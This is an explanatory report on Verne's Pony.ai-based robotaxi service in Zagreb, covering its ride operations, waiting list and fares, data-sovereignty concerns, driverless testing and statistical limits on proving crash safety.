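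If she waits, the turn is easy. The car needs about five seconds to clear the tracks, so it will be gone well before the tram arrives.

If a pedestrian steps out just as the car reaches the crossing, four seconds into the turn, the car has to stop for her. There are only three metres between the tram tracks and the crossing, and the car is more than four metres long, so its back end is still on the tracks. She needs eight seconds to cross, so the car can't move until 12 seconds into the turn, and the tram arrives at 10 seconds. The tram driver would probably brake, but the robotaxi should not depend on that.

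The better plan is therefore to wait before the tracks, even though the turn would probably have gone well. The system keeps updating its predictions while the car waits, and the car can turn once the tram has passed and the woman has crossed or walked away.

A human driver might have caught the woman's eye, seen her wave the car on, and gone. The robotaxi would lose a few seconds, and the driver behind might get annoyed. On a busy street, there is nearly always some chance that somebody will do something dangerous, and if the planning software waited whenever that was possible, the car would never turn. The engineers have to decide how unlikely a danger must be before the car can go.

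The car has a direct connection to Verne's operations centre in case it gets stuck. In Pony.ai's design, remote staff can guide the car, for example by telling it to take another route or pull over, but they do not drive it, which fits Croatian law.

### Dependence on Chinese technology

Under Verne's original plan, a Croatian factory would have built the car and an Israeli company would have supplied the driving system. Verne now relies on China for both, which has raised concerns about what happens to the data the cars collect and who controls the software.

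A robotaxi records the streets wherever it drives. The Next Web's *Pony.ai and Uber to put more than 2,000 Chinese robotaxis* asks where a Chinese system's footage and location data end up and who might get access to them. It adds that European regulators have already started asking Chinese carmakers such questions. But New Mobility News' *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (2026) reports that, according to industry insiders, the EU is giving "zero attention" to where robotaxi technology comes from. Both could be right if regulators have concentrated on ordinary cars and not yet examined robotaxis.

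Neither article includes a reply from Verne or Pony.ai. It is unclear where the companies store the data from Zagreb, or whether Pony.ai's engineers in China can see it. By early December, no Croatian authority appeared to have objected publicly.

China treats this kind of data as sensitive. Its state bodies increasingly describe connected cars as a national security risk, according to *Smartphones on wheels*, a report by the Polish research institute OSW. They worry that the cars could collect data on military sites and critical infrastructure, and that sensitive information could end up abroad. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says Chinese law requires companies to store "important" vehicle data in China and undergo a security assessment before sending any abroad. Important data can include traffic near sensitive areas and images with identifiable faces or number plates. Zagreb's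 robotaxis are likely to record faces and number plates every day, so some of their data would count as important by China's standard.

EU data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries such as China. These limits should cover footage in which people are identifiable. They offer much less protection for a detailed 3D map of a street with nobody in it, which could be more useful to a foreign military than the footage.

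Verne's handful of robotaxis adds almost nothing to the number of Chinese cars in Europe, where Chinese carmakers sold about 810,000 vehicles in 2025, according to OSW. But each robotaxi has far more sensors than an ordinary car and spends its working day in Zagreb, so together they could keep a detailed and current record of the city.

Control of the software may matter more than control of the data, because an update can change how every car in the fleet drives. Pony.ai presumably supplies the updates, but it is unclear who tests them for Zagreb or whether Verne can refuse one. Croatian roadside inspectors can detect an undeclared software version, but their checks don't show what the declared software does.

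Pony.ai's general answer to the risk of hacking is that its remote staff cannot take direct control of a car, so an intruder who broke into the remote assistance system should be unable to steer one. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not protect passengers from a faulty or malicious update to the software that steers the car.

If the EU restricted Chinese driving systems or Pony.ai stopped supplying its own, Verne would still own the cars, and people could still drive them, but it would need another system to run a robotaxi service. New Mobility News sees Chinese companies as dominant in the technology in Europe, but names the British company Wayve and Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA as exceptions. MOIA uses software from Mobileye, Verne's original choice.

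## Selling rides with an operator on board

On 30 March 2026, nine days before the launch, Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, took what the company presented as Europe's first commercial robotaxi ride. Verne released a 20-minute video of the trip, which Juurikas described step by step. Later passengers started their rides in much the same way.

### From order to receipt

A customer chooses a starting point and a destination within the operating area, and the system works out the fastest route. The app matched Pejković with a car marked V45, which arrived in two minutes. Juurikas suspected that Verne had kept the car nearby for the filming. It is unclear whether the app directs customers to fixed pick-up points or lets them choose any kerb where the car can stop.

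The doors stay locked until the customer unlocks them in the app, which should keep people from getting into the wrong car. An outside loudspeaker plays instructions in Croatian for unlocking them. A display on the roof reads "thank you for your patience", presumably for drivers waiting behind the car.

Passengers sit in the back, where a touchscreen works in Croatian or English. They fasten their seat belts and press a button on the screen to set off, as Simmonds explained in *Zagreb Passengers Shower Praise on Verne Robotaxi Service* (2026). During the ride, the screen shows the traffic the car detects and the distance left. Passengers can also use it to adjust the air conditioning, call Verne's support staff or ask the car to pull over. It is unclear how quickly support answers, or where the car would stop if asked to pull over on a fast road.

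The safety operator mostly watches. At one point in the video, the car slowed to 40 km/h when it only needed to slow to 70, and the operator, Dario, said "Reported". His job evidently includes noting mistakes too small to need a takeover. Pejković admitted that such things "take a very long time to fix".

He also said the cars had improved a lot in the four or five months since testing began in Zagreb. The companies had reworked some of the system for Europe, where the cars are not allowed to turn right at a red light as they are in China and the US.

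At the end of the trip, the screen shows the view from the right-hand camera so that passengers can check for cyclists before opening the door. In March they had to get out on the right because the left door, which opens towards the traffic, did not yet work for passengers.

Pejković posted details of a 17.4-kilometre ride that took 26 minutes and cost €1.99, as HrTurizam.hr reported in *Verne launches robotaxi service in Zagreb, citizens are already booking rides* (2026). That is about 11 cents per kilometre. The average speed was about 40 km/h, so the car probably spent much of the trip on faster roads outside the old centre.

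The fare was the same for any distance within the area. HrTurizam.hr called it promotional and compared it with how Uber and the delivery company Glovo entered the Croatian market. Pejković said in AFP's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) that the low price was meant to attract users and encourage feedback, and that it would probably rise as the service grew. It is unclear whether Verne's app still charged €1.99 in December.

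At launch, Verne allowed only two passengers per ride and no pets. The Arcfox, an SUV, therefore carried no more passengers than Verne's own two-seater would.

### Area, hours and fleet

At launch, Pony.ai announced a service area of 90 square kilometres, which did not cover the whole city. In May, Pejković told AFP that the cars served the city centre, parts of the south and the surroundings of the airport. HINA (2026), the Croatian news agency, identified the southern part as Novi Zagreb, across the river Sava from the centre. Verne added a new zone only after checking it in detail. In August the three companies still spoke of "key areas" and promised gradual expansion, but gave no new figure for the size of the service area.

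The airport is in Velika Gorica, a neighbouring town. This makes little difference while an operator can drive, but driverless rides to the airport might need Velika Gorica's approval as well as Zagreb's.

The cars ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. in both April and August, according to *Uber launches robotaxi rides with Verne and Pony.ai in Zagreb* (Alvarez, 2026). They were unavailable to travellers with early flights or people going home from bars at midnight. Because the June sun sets in Zagreb shortly before nine, paid rides that first summer were mostly in daylight and gave the companies little experience of driving passengers at night.

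Verne started with nine cars and had ten by May, when AFP noted that people rarely saw them on the streets. The Next Web pointed out that the companies did not disclose the size of the fleet when Uber joined in August. In October Verne told Mrazović that it planned to have 30 cars in 2027.

### The waiting list

Pony.ai announced on 8 April that "members of the public can now book rides through the Verne app". Croatia Week's *First commercial robotaxi service in Europe launches in Croatia* (2026) repeated the claim, and HrTurizam.hr wrote that citizens were already booking. But Juurikas reported the same day that the app was for people Verne had accepted from a waiting list.

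A month later Verne was still using the list. Pejković told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by Claims Journal (2026), that about 300 people had access to the app and another 4,000 were waiting. Only about 7% of those who had signed up could book a ride. In *Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service Rolls Out in Zagreb*, Simmonds (2026) also described the customers as "selected users" who had joined the list early.

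The announcement was narrowly true, because at least some members of the public could pay for a ride. But most readers would have taken it to mean that anyone could download the app and order a car, which was not the case in April and May. Neither Pony.ai's announcement nor Croatia Week's article mentioned the list.

The first clear date for wider access is 19 August, when Uber began offering the cars to its customers in Zagreb. The companies announced no waiting list, and they probably would have mentioned one, because the British company Wayve did so for a similar launch. Alvarez reported in the same article that Wayve began carrying Uber customers in London a day later, and that Wayve said the rides were for people selected from an interest list.

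Verne may have let many more people onto its own app before then, but it is unclear when, or whether the list has closed. Filip Cindrić, its director of operations, did not mention a list when he explained in October how customers book.

### Booking through Uber

Because Uber customers can request only an UberX or a Comfort, getting one of Verne's cars is a matter of luck. Verne has about ten cars in the city, and some are busy with its own customers, so someone who wants a robotaxi could request several rides and get a human driver every time.

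Customers can apparently decline a robotaxi. Matanović wrote that the app "offers" one, and wondered whether people in Zagreb would prefer a human or an algorithm. Glas Slavonije's *Zagreb postao prvi europski grad u kojem korisnici preko Uberove aplikacije mogu* (2026) also called it an option. Neither description makes clear whether customers who decline have to wait longer for another car.

The Next Web reports that the app shows the price in the same place as for any other Uber ride. The companies did not announce a special fare. Verne charges €1.99 a ride, which Claims Journal described as a fraction of the cost of a regular taxi. If Uber charges its usual prices, the same trip in the same car could cost far more through Uber. Comfort also normally costs more than UberX, so two Uber customers might pay different amounts for the same robotaxi.

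At the launch, Uber customers could travel in key parts of Zagreb, including the centre, according to *Uber pokreće autonomne vožnje u Europi, Zagreb prvi* (2026), a report by Croatia's public broadcaster, HRT. It is unclear whether this meant all of Verne's operating area or only part of it, and whether Uber customers could ride to the airport.

Uber says self-driving cars must satisfy regulators and its own safety standards before it adds them to its app. Uber's standards could be a useful outside check on Verne and Pony.ai, but it is unclear what those standards are. Uber is also a current or future investor in Verne, so it has a financial interest in whether the cars pass.

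### Rides with journalists

Verne took several journalists for rides in May, with an operator in the driver's seat. Deni Link, a Verne employee, was the operator on AFP's ride and never had to intervene. The car made one sudden stop, when an oncoming vehicle strayed into the wrong lane, and a recorded voice then apologized for braking.

Stopping was probably the right response. But a passenger in the back can't easily tell whether a good driver would have seen the other vehicle sooner and braked more gently.

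The Bloomberg reporter's car overtook slow-moving vehicles and steered smoothly around a manhole. These are small achievements, but they require some judgement. A more cautious system might have stayed behind the slow vehicles.

On 13 May a photographer took pictures of another press ride, from Verne's offices in Buzin, in the south of the city, to the Arena Zagreb sports hall and back. Glas Slavonije's caption describes the route but not how the car drove. Mrazović's ride to the airport in October was a demonstration with nobody in the driver's seat.

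AFP and Bloomberg did not mention the weather or describe their routes in detail, so it is hard to judge how difficult the rides were for the car. Cindrić also accompanied AFP's reporter. There is no sign that Verne chose an easy route or prepared the car specially, but a company showing its service to the press has a strong incentive to do both.

Evidence about ordinary rides comes almost entirely from Verne. Cindrić told AFP in May that 90% of passengers had rated the service four or five stars out of five. He also said most rides took place "without any intervention" by the operator, and that there had been no reported collisions over tens of thousands of kilometres.

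The ratings came from people who were keen enough to join a waiting list and paid €1.99. They were probably more forgiving than someone paying a normal fare and late for a train. Even so, one passenger in ten gave three stars or fewer, and it would be useful to know why. Simmonds's article has a headline about passengers showering praise on the service, but it relies on Verne's own figure and quotes no passengers.

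"Most rides" is too vague to show how often operators intervene. It would be accurate whether they intervened on two rides in five or one in a thousand. A useful figure would give takeovers per kilometre and separate those that prevented a crash from those that only saved time. Verne does not appear to have published such a figure.

### What 5,000 rides amount to

Verne told Mrazović that it had completed more than 5,000 rides between its launch in April and 13 October, or about 27 a day over 188 days. If the fleet stayed at ten cars, each car averaged fewer than three rides a day.

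| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rides per day | 27 |
| Rides per car per day | 2.7 |
| Time between one ride and the next, per car | About 5 hours |
| Time with passengers, per car per day | About 70 minutes |
| Share of the 14 opening hours spent with passengers | About 8% |

The last two estimates assume that every ride took 26 minutes, like the one on Pejković's receipt. Shorter trips within the centre would lower both estimates. Even if "more than 5,000" means nearly 6,000, that would be only about 32 rides a day, or just over three per car.

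The service is very small for a capital city. With at most two passengers per ride, it would have carried no more than about 54 people on an average day. If Verne reaches its target of 30 cars and each car gives as many rides as before, it will provide about 80 rides a day.

At an average of 27 rides a day, Verne's service would have completed about 700 rides in its first four weeks. Even if every ride had been as long as Pejković's, they would total only about 12,000 kilometres. The "tens of thousands of kilometres" without a reported collision in Verne's May safety record therefore probably included a lot of testing and driving without customers.

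Customers may not have paid for all 5,000 rides. When Uber joined, Verne said it had completed thousands of "autonomous rides", which could include free trips for journalists, guests or staff. Alvarez used the same phrase but elsewhere in the article called them "paid rides". Verne has not published separate figures for its own app and Uber's.

The total also does not show whether Uber brought in many customers. Verne had completed "thousands" of rides by 19 August, after 133 days. That could mean 2,000, in which case it completed about 3,000 in the following 55 days and its pace rose from about 15 rides a day to 55. It could also mean 4,000, in which case the pace fell from about 30 a day to 18.

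The low number of rides also does not mean that few people wanted one. For at least the first month, Verne let only about 300 people book. If nobody else had joined, 5,000 rides over six months would have averaged about 17 per person, which is quite a lot for a service that covered only part of the city. Every car needed an operator, and keeping one car on the road for all 98 opening hours a week takes more than two full-time operators, so Verne may not have used the whole fleet every day.

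The 4,000-person waiting list is weak evidence of lasting demand. Many people may have wanted to try a robotaxi just once, at a fare so low it hardly mattered. Outsiders could measure demand only if Verne published how many requests it turned down, how long customers waited and how many came back once they had to pay a normal fare.

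## Deciding when the operator can leave the car

On 10 September 2026, Verne and Pony.ai began running cars in Zagreb traffic with nobody in the driver's seat. On paid rides, the safety operator is the only person who can brake in time when something goes wrong. The companies and the authorities therefore need good evidence that the system can drive safely without an operator before they remove one, but little of that evidence is public.

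### The tests between Buzin and the airport

The test cars run between Verne's headquarters in Buzin and Franjo Tuđman Airport and carry only invited passengers. Customers cannot order them through Verne's app or Uber's, and Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (2026) describes the rides as not yet commercial.

The companies give the route's total length as 22 kilometres, which probably counts both directions. Pavić (2026), in *Iskušali smo robotaksi*, described a ride from Buzin to the airport that took about 17 minutes. If the ride was 22 kilometres, the car averaged 78 km/h on a road with traffic lights, though it may not exceed 80 km/h. If it was 11 kilometres, the average was a more believable 39 km/h.

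The speed limit also affects which roads the cars use. Vitas (2026) explained in *FOTO/VIDEO* that the car avoids the city's bypass and drives to the airport on the road towards Velika Gorica, passing the old terminal. The tests therefore include junctions and pedestrian crossings but no motorway driving.

Avto magazin considers the route a much better test than a few kilometres of quiet streets, because the cars meet the same traffic as on an ordinary airport trip. That is fair, but the cars don't have to turn across tram tracks on this route, since trams don't run as far south as Buzin. They also don't drive through the narrow streets of the old centre, where many paying passengers will want to go.

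### What the remote staff can do

Verne's staff watch the test cars from a control centre. They can approve an action when a car cannot determine what to do, but they cannot take over the driving, as Pejković confirmed in the video of his March ride.

Juurikas noted that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, works in the same way, while Tesla has confirmed that its staff can also drive its cars remotely at low speed.

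A remote operator can help with slow problems, such as a blocked street, but not if a child runs into the road. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second, so the emergency would be over before the operator understood what she was seeing. She also has no brake to press.

This limit makes network delays less dangerous. A one-second delay could cause a crash if staff drove the car over a mobile network, but it only makes passengers wait when staff just respond to the car's requests for guidance.

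Pejković also said that the car can drive without an internet connection, so a short gap in coverage should not matter. Under the 60-second limit in the transport ministry's draft rules, a car doing 80 km/h could travel 1.3 kilometres with nobody watching before it had to bring itself to a safe stop. It is unclear whether the test cars use the same limit, or how many of them one person watches.

A larger service could also run short of remote staff when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but had sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The staff fell behind because so many requests came in together, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. With 30 cars,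 Verne would get far fewer requests, but it would also have fewer staff to answer them.

### Employees first, then the public

In May, Verne told AFP that it aimed to make the service fully driverless by the end of 2026 if regulators agreed. By October, its target had moved to 2027.

Verne told Mrazović that it will first extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across Zagreb and run an employee-only service on them. In 2027 it wants to open driverless rides to everyone. Selling these rides also requires permission from the city and the transport ministry.

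The operating area for paid rides had grown to more than 100 square kilometres by September, according to Alvarez (2026) in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe*. A city area of that size contains many hundreds of kilometres of streets, compared with the 100 kilometres of routes. Even after the next expansion, employees may be able to travel without an operator on only some of the streets where customers already travel with one. Verne and Pony.ai aim to cover the whole area eventually.

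Starting with employees makes sense because they know what the car should do, they can describe a fault precisely, and Verne can cancel their rides at an hour's notice without upsetting customers. But employees won't get in drunk, leave a door open or panic when the car hesitates, so Verne will learn less from the internal service about how the public behaves. The service also exposes many pedestrians and cyclists on those 100 kilometres to the cars, though they have not agreed to take part.

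Pejković told Pavić that Verne would learn as much as possible with a limited fleet and adapt to the city and its customers before expanding. It did not want to put a hundred cars in the city and only then work out how to run them.

He also said that Verne already had 30 cars in Zagreb and that more than 10,000 people were waiting to use the service. A week earlier, Mrazović had said that Verne planned to have a fleet of 30 in 2027. Both could be right if Verne had received the cars but not put them all into service. The waiting list had more than doubled since May, so Verne was evidently still restricting access to its own app six months after the launch.

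### The October rides

In October, Verne invited several journalists to ride without an operator. Vitas rode in the rain, which he welcomed as a chance to see how the car coped, and called its behaviour flawless. Mrazović also had a flawless ride. The car obeyed signs and traffic lights, handled the junctions and never braked suddenly.

Pavić, who admitted knowing little about technology, got a short lesson from a Verne employee before setting off alone. Passengers start the car by sliding a white dot across a small screen. Any fear soon passed, and Pavić concluded that the car needed no driver.

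A cyclist appeared suddenly during the ride described in tportal's *Isprobali smo Verneov robotaksi* (2026), so Verne evidently ran these demonstrations on streets open to other traffic.

The rides show that the system can complete the trip to the airport in ordinary traffic, including in the rain, which was not certain a year earlier. But a passenger can judge only comfort, not safety, from a 17-minute ride. A system that caused an injury on one trip in a thousand would be far too dangerous to use, yet ten journalists could each take a ride with a 99% chance that no one would be hurt.

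Passenger ratings have the same weakness. In *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, the companies reported an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 for the paid rides. Passengers can feel hard braking, but most won't notice when the car passes a cyclist too closely.

### What to find out before she leaves

The most useful evidence from the paid rides is how often the operator took over, and why. A company can count the takeovers and use the recorded data to simulate what the car would have done without them. Sometimes it would have stopped in time, and the operator was just being careful. Sometimes it would have blocked a junction, which is a nuisance. In a few cases it might have hit somebody, and the engineers need to fix the cause of each of those before they remove the operator.

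Takeovers are also common enough to measure quickly. If operators took over once every 1,000 kilometres, Verne would record about 200 takeovers in 200,000 kilometres, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. Crashes are rarer, so learning from them would take far longer.

The rate of operator takeovers is easy to misuse. For years, California required companies to report takeovers, and critics complained that each company decided which ones counted and could improve its rate by choosing easy roads. An operator who fears looking bad may also take over too late. The rate is most useful for comparing one company with itself over time, on the same streets and with the same definition of a takeover.

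Simulations and staged tests cover dangers that rarely occur on the road. On a closed track, engineers can pull a dummy child out from behind a parked van, switch off a sensor or cut the connection to the control centre. In simulation, they can repeat a scene thousands of times with small changes, such as a wetter road or a faster child, but they have to check the results against real events.

A safety case brings all of this together in a written argument that the car is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. One claim might be that the car will give way to people crossing to a tram stop at night. The company would have to list the tests that support the claim, the conditions they covered and the assumptions behind them. A critic could then point out a situation the tests missed, such as a person in dark clothes stepping out from behind a tram. Critics couldn't identify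 such a specific gap if the company published only its total mileage.

The last kind of evidence is how the cars' crash rate compares with that of human drivers on similar roads. People care about this evidence most, and it takes the longest to obtain.

Very little of this was public for Zagreb by early December 2026:

| Evidence | What was public |
|---|---|
| Distance driven | More than 200,000 km between early April and 10 September |
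| Takeovers by operators | Verne's statement in May that "most rides" needed none |
| Simulated and staged tests | No results for Zagreb apparent |
| Safety case | None apparent |
| Crashes | Verne's statement in May that there had been no reported collisions, and a press report of one in November |
| Comparison with human drivers | None apparent |

The authorities may know much more. The companies said in September that they had the approvals needed to test with passengers on public roads. But no Croatian authority appears to have published its reasons for allowing the tests, so other road users in Zagreb have to trust that someone checked before the driver's seat was left empty.

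### What a clean record can prove

A fleet that drives n kilometres without a certain kind of crash may have been lucky, so its true crash rate could still be well above zero. Statisticians use a simple rule to calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

If crashes happen independently at a true rate of r per kilometre, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of having no crashes would have been less than 5%.

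Verne had completed about 5,000 paid rides by mid-October. Assuming an average ride of 10 kilometres, passengers travelled about 50,000 kilometres. If there were no injury crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 3 divided by 50,000, or 60 per million kilometres.

The companies report that the fleet had covered more than 200,000 kilometres by 10 September, which Alvarez describes as autonomous. That lowers the bound to 15 per million kilometres. The cars probably drove most of this distance without customers. At the average pace, Verne would have completed about 4,200 paid rides by then. At 10 kilometres each, those rides would make up about a fifth of the total.

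For comparison, Croatia had 10,734 crashes with casualties in 2024 that killed 239 people and injured 14,297, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Registered Road Vehicles and Road Traffic Accidents, 2024* (2025). The report does not give the distance driven, so a rate per kilometre has to be estimated. If the country's roughly 2.66 million registered vehicles averaged 10,000 kilometres each that year, they drove about 27 billion kilometres in total, and the rate was about 0.4 crashes with casualties per million kilometres.

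This is a rough benchmark. An average of 15,000 kilometres per vehicle would lower it to about 0.27. On the other hand, many crashes involve two vehicles, so the average vehicle is in an injury crash more often than 0.4 times per million kilometres, perhaps nearly twice as often. City streets also differ from the motorways and country roads in the national total. None of this changes the comparison much, because the gap is so large:

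| Distance without an injury crash | Upper bound per million km |
|---|---|
| 50,000 km (5,000 rides of 10 km) | 60 |
| 200,000 km (Verne's fleet by 10 September) | 15 |
| 7.5 million km | 0.4, the rough Croatian average |

The bound of 15 is almost 40 times the Croatian average of 0.4 injury crashes per million kilometres. A clean record over this distance could not rule out that Verne's cars are that much more dangerous than other cars, though it doesn't show that they are. An average human driver would also have about a 92% chance of covering 200,000 kilometres without an injury crash.

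Verne's first ten cars together covered about 1,300 kilometres a day between April and September. At that rate, they would take almost 16 years to reach 7.5 million kilometres, and an injury crash during that time would raise the required distance. Thirty cars with the same average daily distance per car would take over five years.

Deaths are rarer still. On the same assumptions, Croatia has about one road death per 111 million kilometres, so a fleet would have to drive about 330 million kilometres without one to show that its death rate was no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same calculation for the United States in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and got 275 million miles, or about 440 million kilometres. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving alone before selling them, and would need other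 methods too.

### Why the operator's kilometres count for less

Another weakness of the 200,000 kilometres as evidence for driverless rides is that nearly all of them were driven with an operator in the car. They measure how safe the system and the operator are together, and more driving with an operator would not fix this.

Suppose the system makes a mistake every 100,000 kilometres that would injure someone if the operator didn't intervene, and an attentive operator catches 95% of these mistakes. The fleet then has 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres, which is close to the rough Croatian average. Without the operator, the same system would have 10 per million kilometres, twenty times as many.

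In this example, the fleet would still have about a 90% chance of driving 200,000 kilometres without an injury crash. But the operators would probably have prevented about two serious crashes, and their takeover reports would show that the system was not ready.

An operator can also make the record look worse. She may take over when the car was about to do the right thing and steer it into danger. She may also stop paying attention, because watching a car that nearly always drives well is dull. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the operator had been watching a television programme on her phone. A person in the seat therefore offers less protection than people might expect, though a poor operator is not a reason to trust the system more.

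Removing the operator also makes it harder to clear a car that has stopped and can't continue on its own. An operator on board can drive it away after a few seconds, but without one the car may block a lane until remote staff find a solution or somebody arrives to move it. The companies can only learn how often that happens by running cars without operators, which is a good argument for testing them on one route first.

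### The November collision

*FOTO Rimčev robotaksi sudjelovao u prometnoj nesreći, imamo reakciju iz Vernea* (Butinović and Matanović, 2026) reported on 22 November that one of Verne's robotaxis had been in a collision at a junction in Zagreb, apparently that of Avenija Marina Držića and Branimirova, near the main bus station. Those involved had moved the vehicles off the road, and the police and Verne were still gathering information about the cause.

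The junction is several kilometres north of the driverless route, so there was probably an operator in the car. If so, besides who was at fault, it matters whether the system or the operator was driving at the moment of impact and whether she had tried to intervene. A crash is weak evidence against the system if another driver hit the robotaxi from behind, and much stronger evidence if the robotaxi pulled out in front of somebody, particularly if the operator also missed the danger.

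The law requires the owner of a fully automated vehicle to store the driving data from a crash. If the authorities class Verne's cars as fully automated, the company should be able to answer both questions.

One collision is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the fleet kept up its earlier pace, it had driven about 290,000 kilometres by then. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one collision per 60,000 kilometres to one per several million.

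After the collision, however, Verne no longer has the clean record it had in May. The company will now have to explain how many collisions there have been and how serious they were, as every large robotaxi company eventually does.

### Pony.ai's record

Pony.ai has far more experience than Verne's fleet can provide. By September 2026, its cars had driven more than 100 million kilometres autonomously worldwide, including over 40 million with no safety operator. Sia (2026) reports in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* that the company runs paid driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

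Forty million kilometres is enough for a rough comparison of injury crash rates. At the rough Croatian rate, human drivers would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance. If Pony.ai's cars had had none, the upper bound on their rate would be 0.075 per million kilometres, less than a fifth of the Croatian figure. If they had had 50, their rate would be about three times the Croatian figure, a serious problem for the company.

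But the September announcement gives only the distance, not the number of crashes. Pony.ai does not appear to have published a full count that outsiders could check against police or insurance records. The 40 million kilometres show that Chinese authorities have let the cars keep running for a long time and that Pony.ai can manage a driverless service from day to day, but without a crash count they don't show how often its cars hurt people.

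Pony.ai's publicly known incidents include a robotaxi that caught fire on a road in Beijing in May 2025, without injuring anyone. The best-documented failure happened in the United States, where reporting rules are stricter. In October 2021 a Pony.ai car testing without a driver in Fremont, California, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, said a software check had wrongly detected a problem with the car's location and shut down the driving system. The car crashed less than 2.5 seconds later.

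California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing, and the company recalled the software in three cars. In 2022 the state also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, because the company had failed to monitor their driving records.

Pony.ai has redesigned its system in the years since the Fremont crash, and the Zagreb cars have fallback modes, run on separate sensors and computers, that should handle this sort of shutdown. The crash is still a useful warning about relying on mileage, because the fault appeared only in rare circumstances and a system could drive a very long way before encountering them.

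Some of the Chinese experience should carry over to Zagreb, but some may not. Pedestrians have much the same shape in both places, and a computer that survives a power failure in Shenzhen should survive one in Croatia. Pejković told Vitas that the companies had finished adapting the system from Chinese traffic. But the more they had to change for Zagreb, the less the kilometres driven in China prove about the version used in Zagreb.

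### Waymo's crash studies

Waymo offers the best evidence that a driverless taxi can be safer than human drivers. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025) compares the two. "Rider-only" means that nobody was in the driver's seat.

By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) in this way in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crash data from the reports companies must send to NHTSA. For the human crash rate, they used official data for similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. The matching matters because a taxi in central San Francisco meets far more pedestrians per kilometre than an average American car.

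Waymo's cars did much better than this benchmark:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury, between vehicles at a junction | 96% |
| Any injury, involving a pedestrian | 92% |
| Any injury, involving a cyclist | 82% |
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% |

The figure for junctions has a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it rests on only a few crashes. Kusano and colleagues divided the crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers.

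Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which is a good reason to read their study carefully. But they used crash reports that outsiders can also see, and Waymo publishes its mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. Hiding an injury would be harder for Waymo than choosing a flattering benchmark, so the choice of human drivers for comparison deserves more suspicion than the crash count.

Critics also point out that the average human driver is an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic braking. A sober taxi driver in a new car would do better. Waymo's defenders can reply that pedestrians have to share the road with all of these drivers. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed the objection in a study covering 25.3 million miles. They found that Waymo had 90% fewer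 insurance claims for injuries and 86% fewer for property damage than drivers of recent cars with modern safety technology.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that nobody can yet know whether these cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The RAND calculation supports his argument, since 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the distance needed to find out, even with no deaths at all. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, because the same sorts of crash usually cause both. But it would not reveal a rare fault that kills people in a way human drivers seldom do.

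Even if every number in the study is right, the results apply only to Waymo. Its cars have different sensors and software from Pony.ai's, and its engineers spent years in the cities where it operates. The study shows that a driverless taxi service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it is unreasonable to dismiss Verne's plan as impossible. But the study can't show that Verne has achieved a similar result.

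The method would be easier to reproduce in Zagreb than the results. Croatian police data could provide a crash rate for human drivers on the streets where Verne operates. Verne could publish its driverless distance separately from the distance driven with operators, list every collision, and state which software version was driving. There would be too little data for firm conclusions in the first few years, but people could see whether the results were improving.

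Crash numbers would still not be enough to justify removing the operator. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. Nobody was hurt, so a study of injury crashes would not include these cases, but Waymo had to recall its software. Zagreb has a similar danger, because at some stops passengers step from the tram straight onto the road. A robotaxi could drive past a tram's open doors many times before it hit anyone.

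## Paying for the service, and what it means for drivers

Verne almost certainly loses money on every ride. At €1.99 each, the launch price in Verne's own app, its first 5,000 or so rides would have brought in about €10,000 over six months, which probably wouldn't cover one safety operator's wages. Uber's fares may be higher, but they could hardly pay for ten cars and their safety operators. Private investors cover the difference. Verne also received public money, which it says it spent on a separate project, its own two-seat car.

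### The investors

Verne's private funding has grown slowly. A round that closed in early 2024 brought the total to about €100 million, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Project 3 Mobility raises €100 million to develop autonomous driving ecosystem*. One investor was TASARU, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The total had passed €140 million by September 2026, and in October Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, told Mrazović that it was over €150 million.

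Pejković named Uber, the carmaker Kia and the Saudi fund as existing investors who were ready to put in more. Uber had announced in March that it intended to invest and had evidently since done so, though the amount is still unclear. He expected the next round to be much larger, to bring in new investors and to pay for expansion into other cities. Those investors will be relying mostly on the other cities for their return, because a ten-car service in Zagreb could never repay €150 million.

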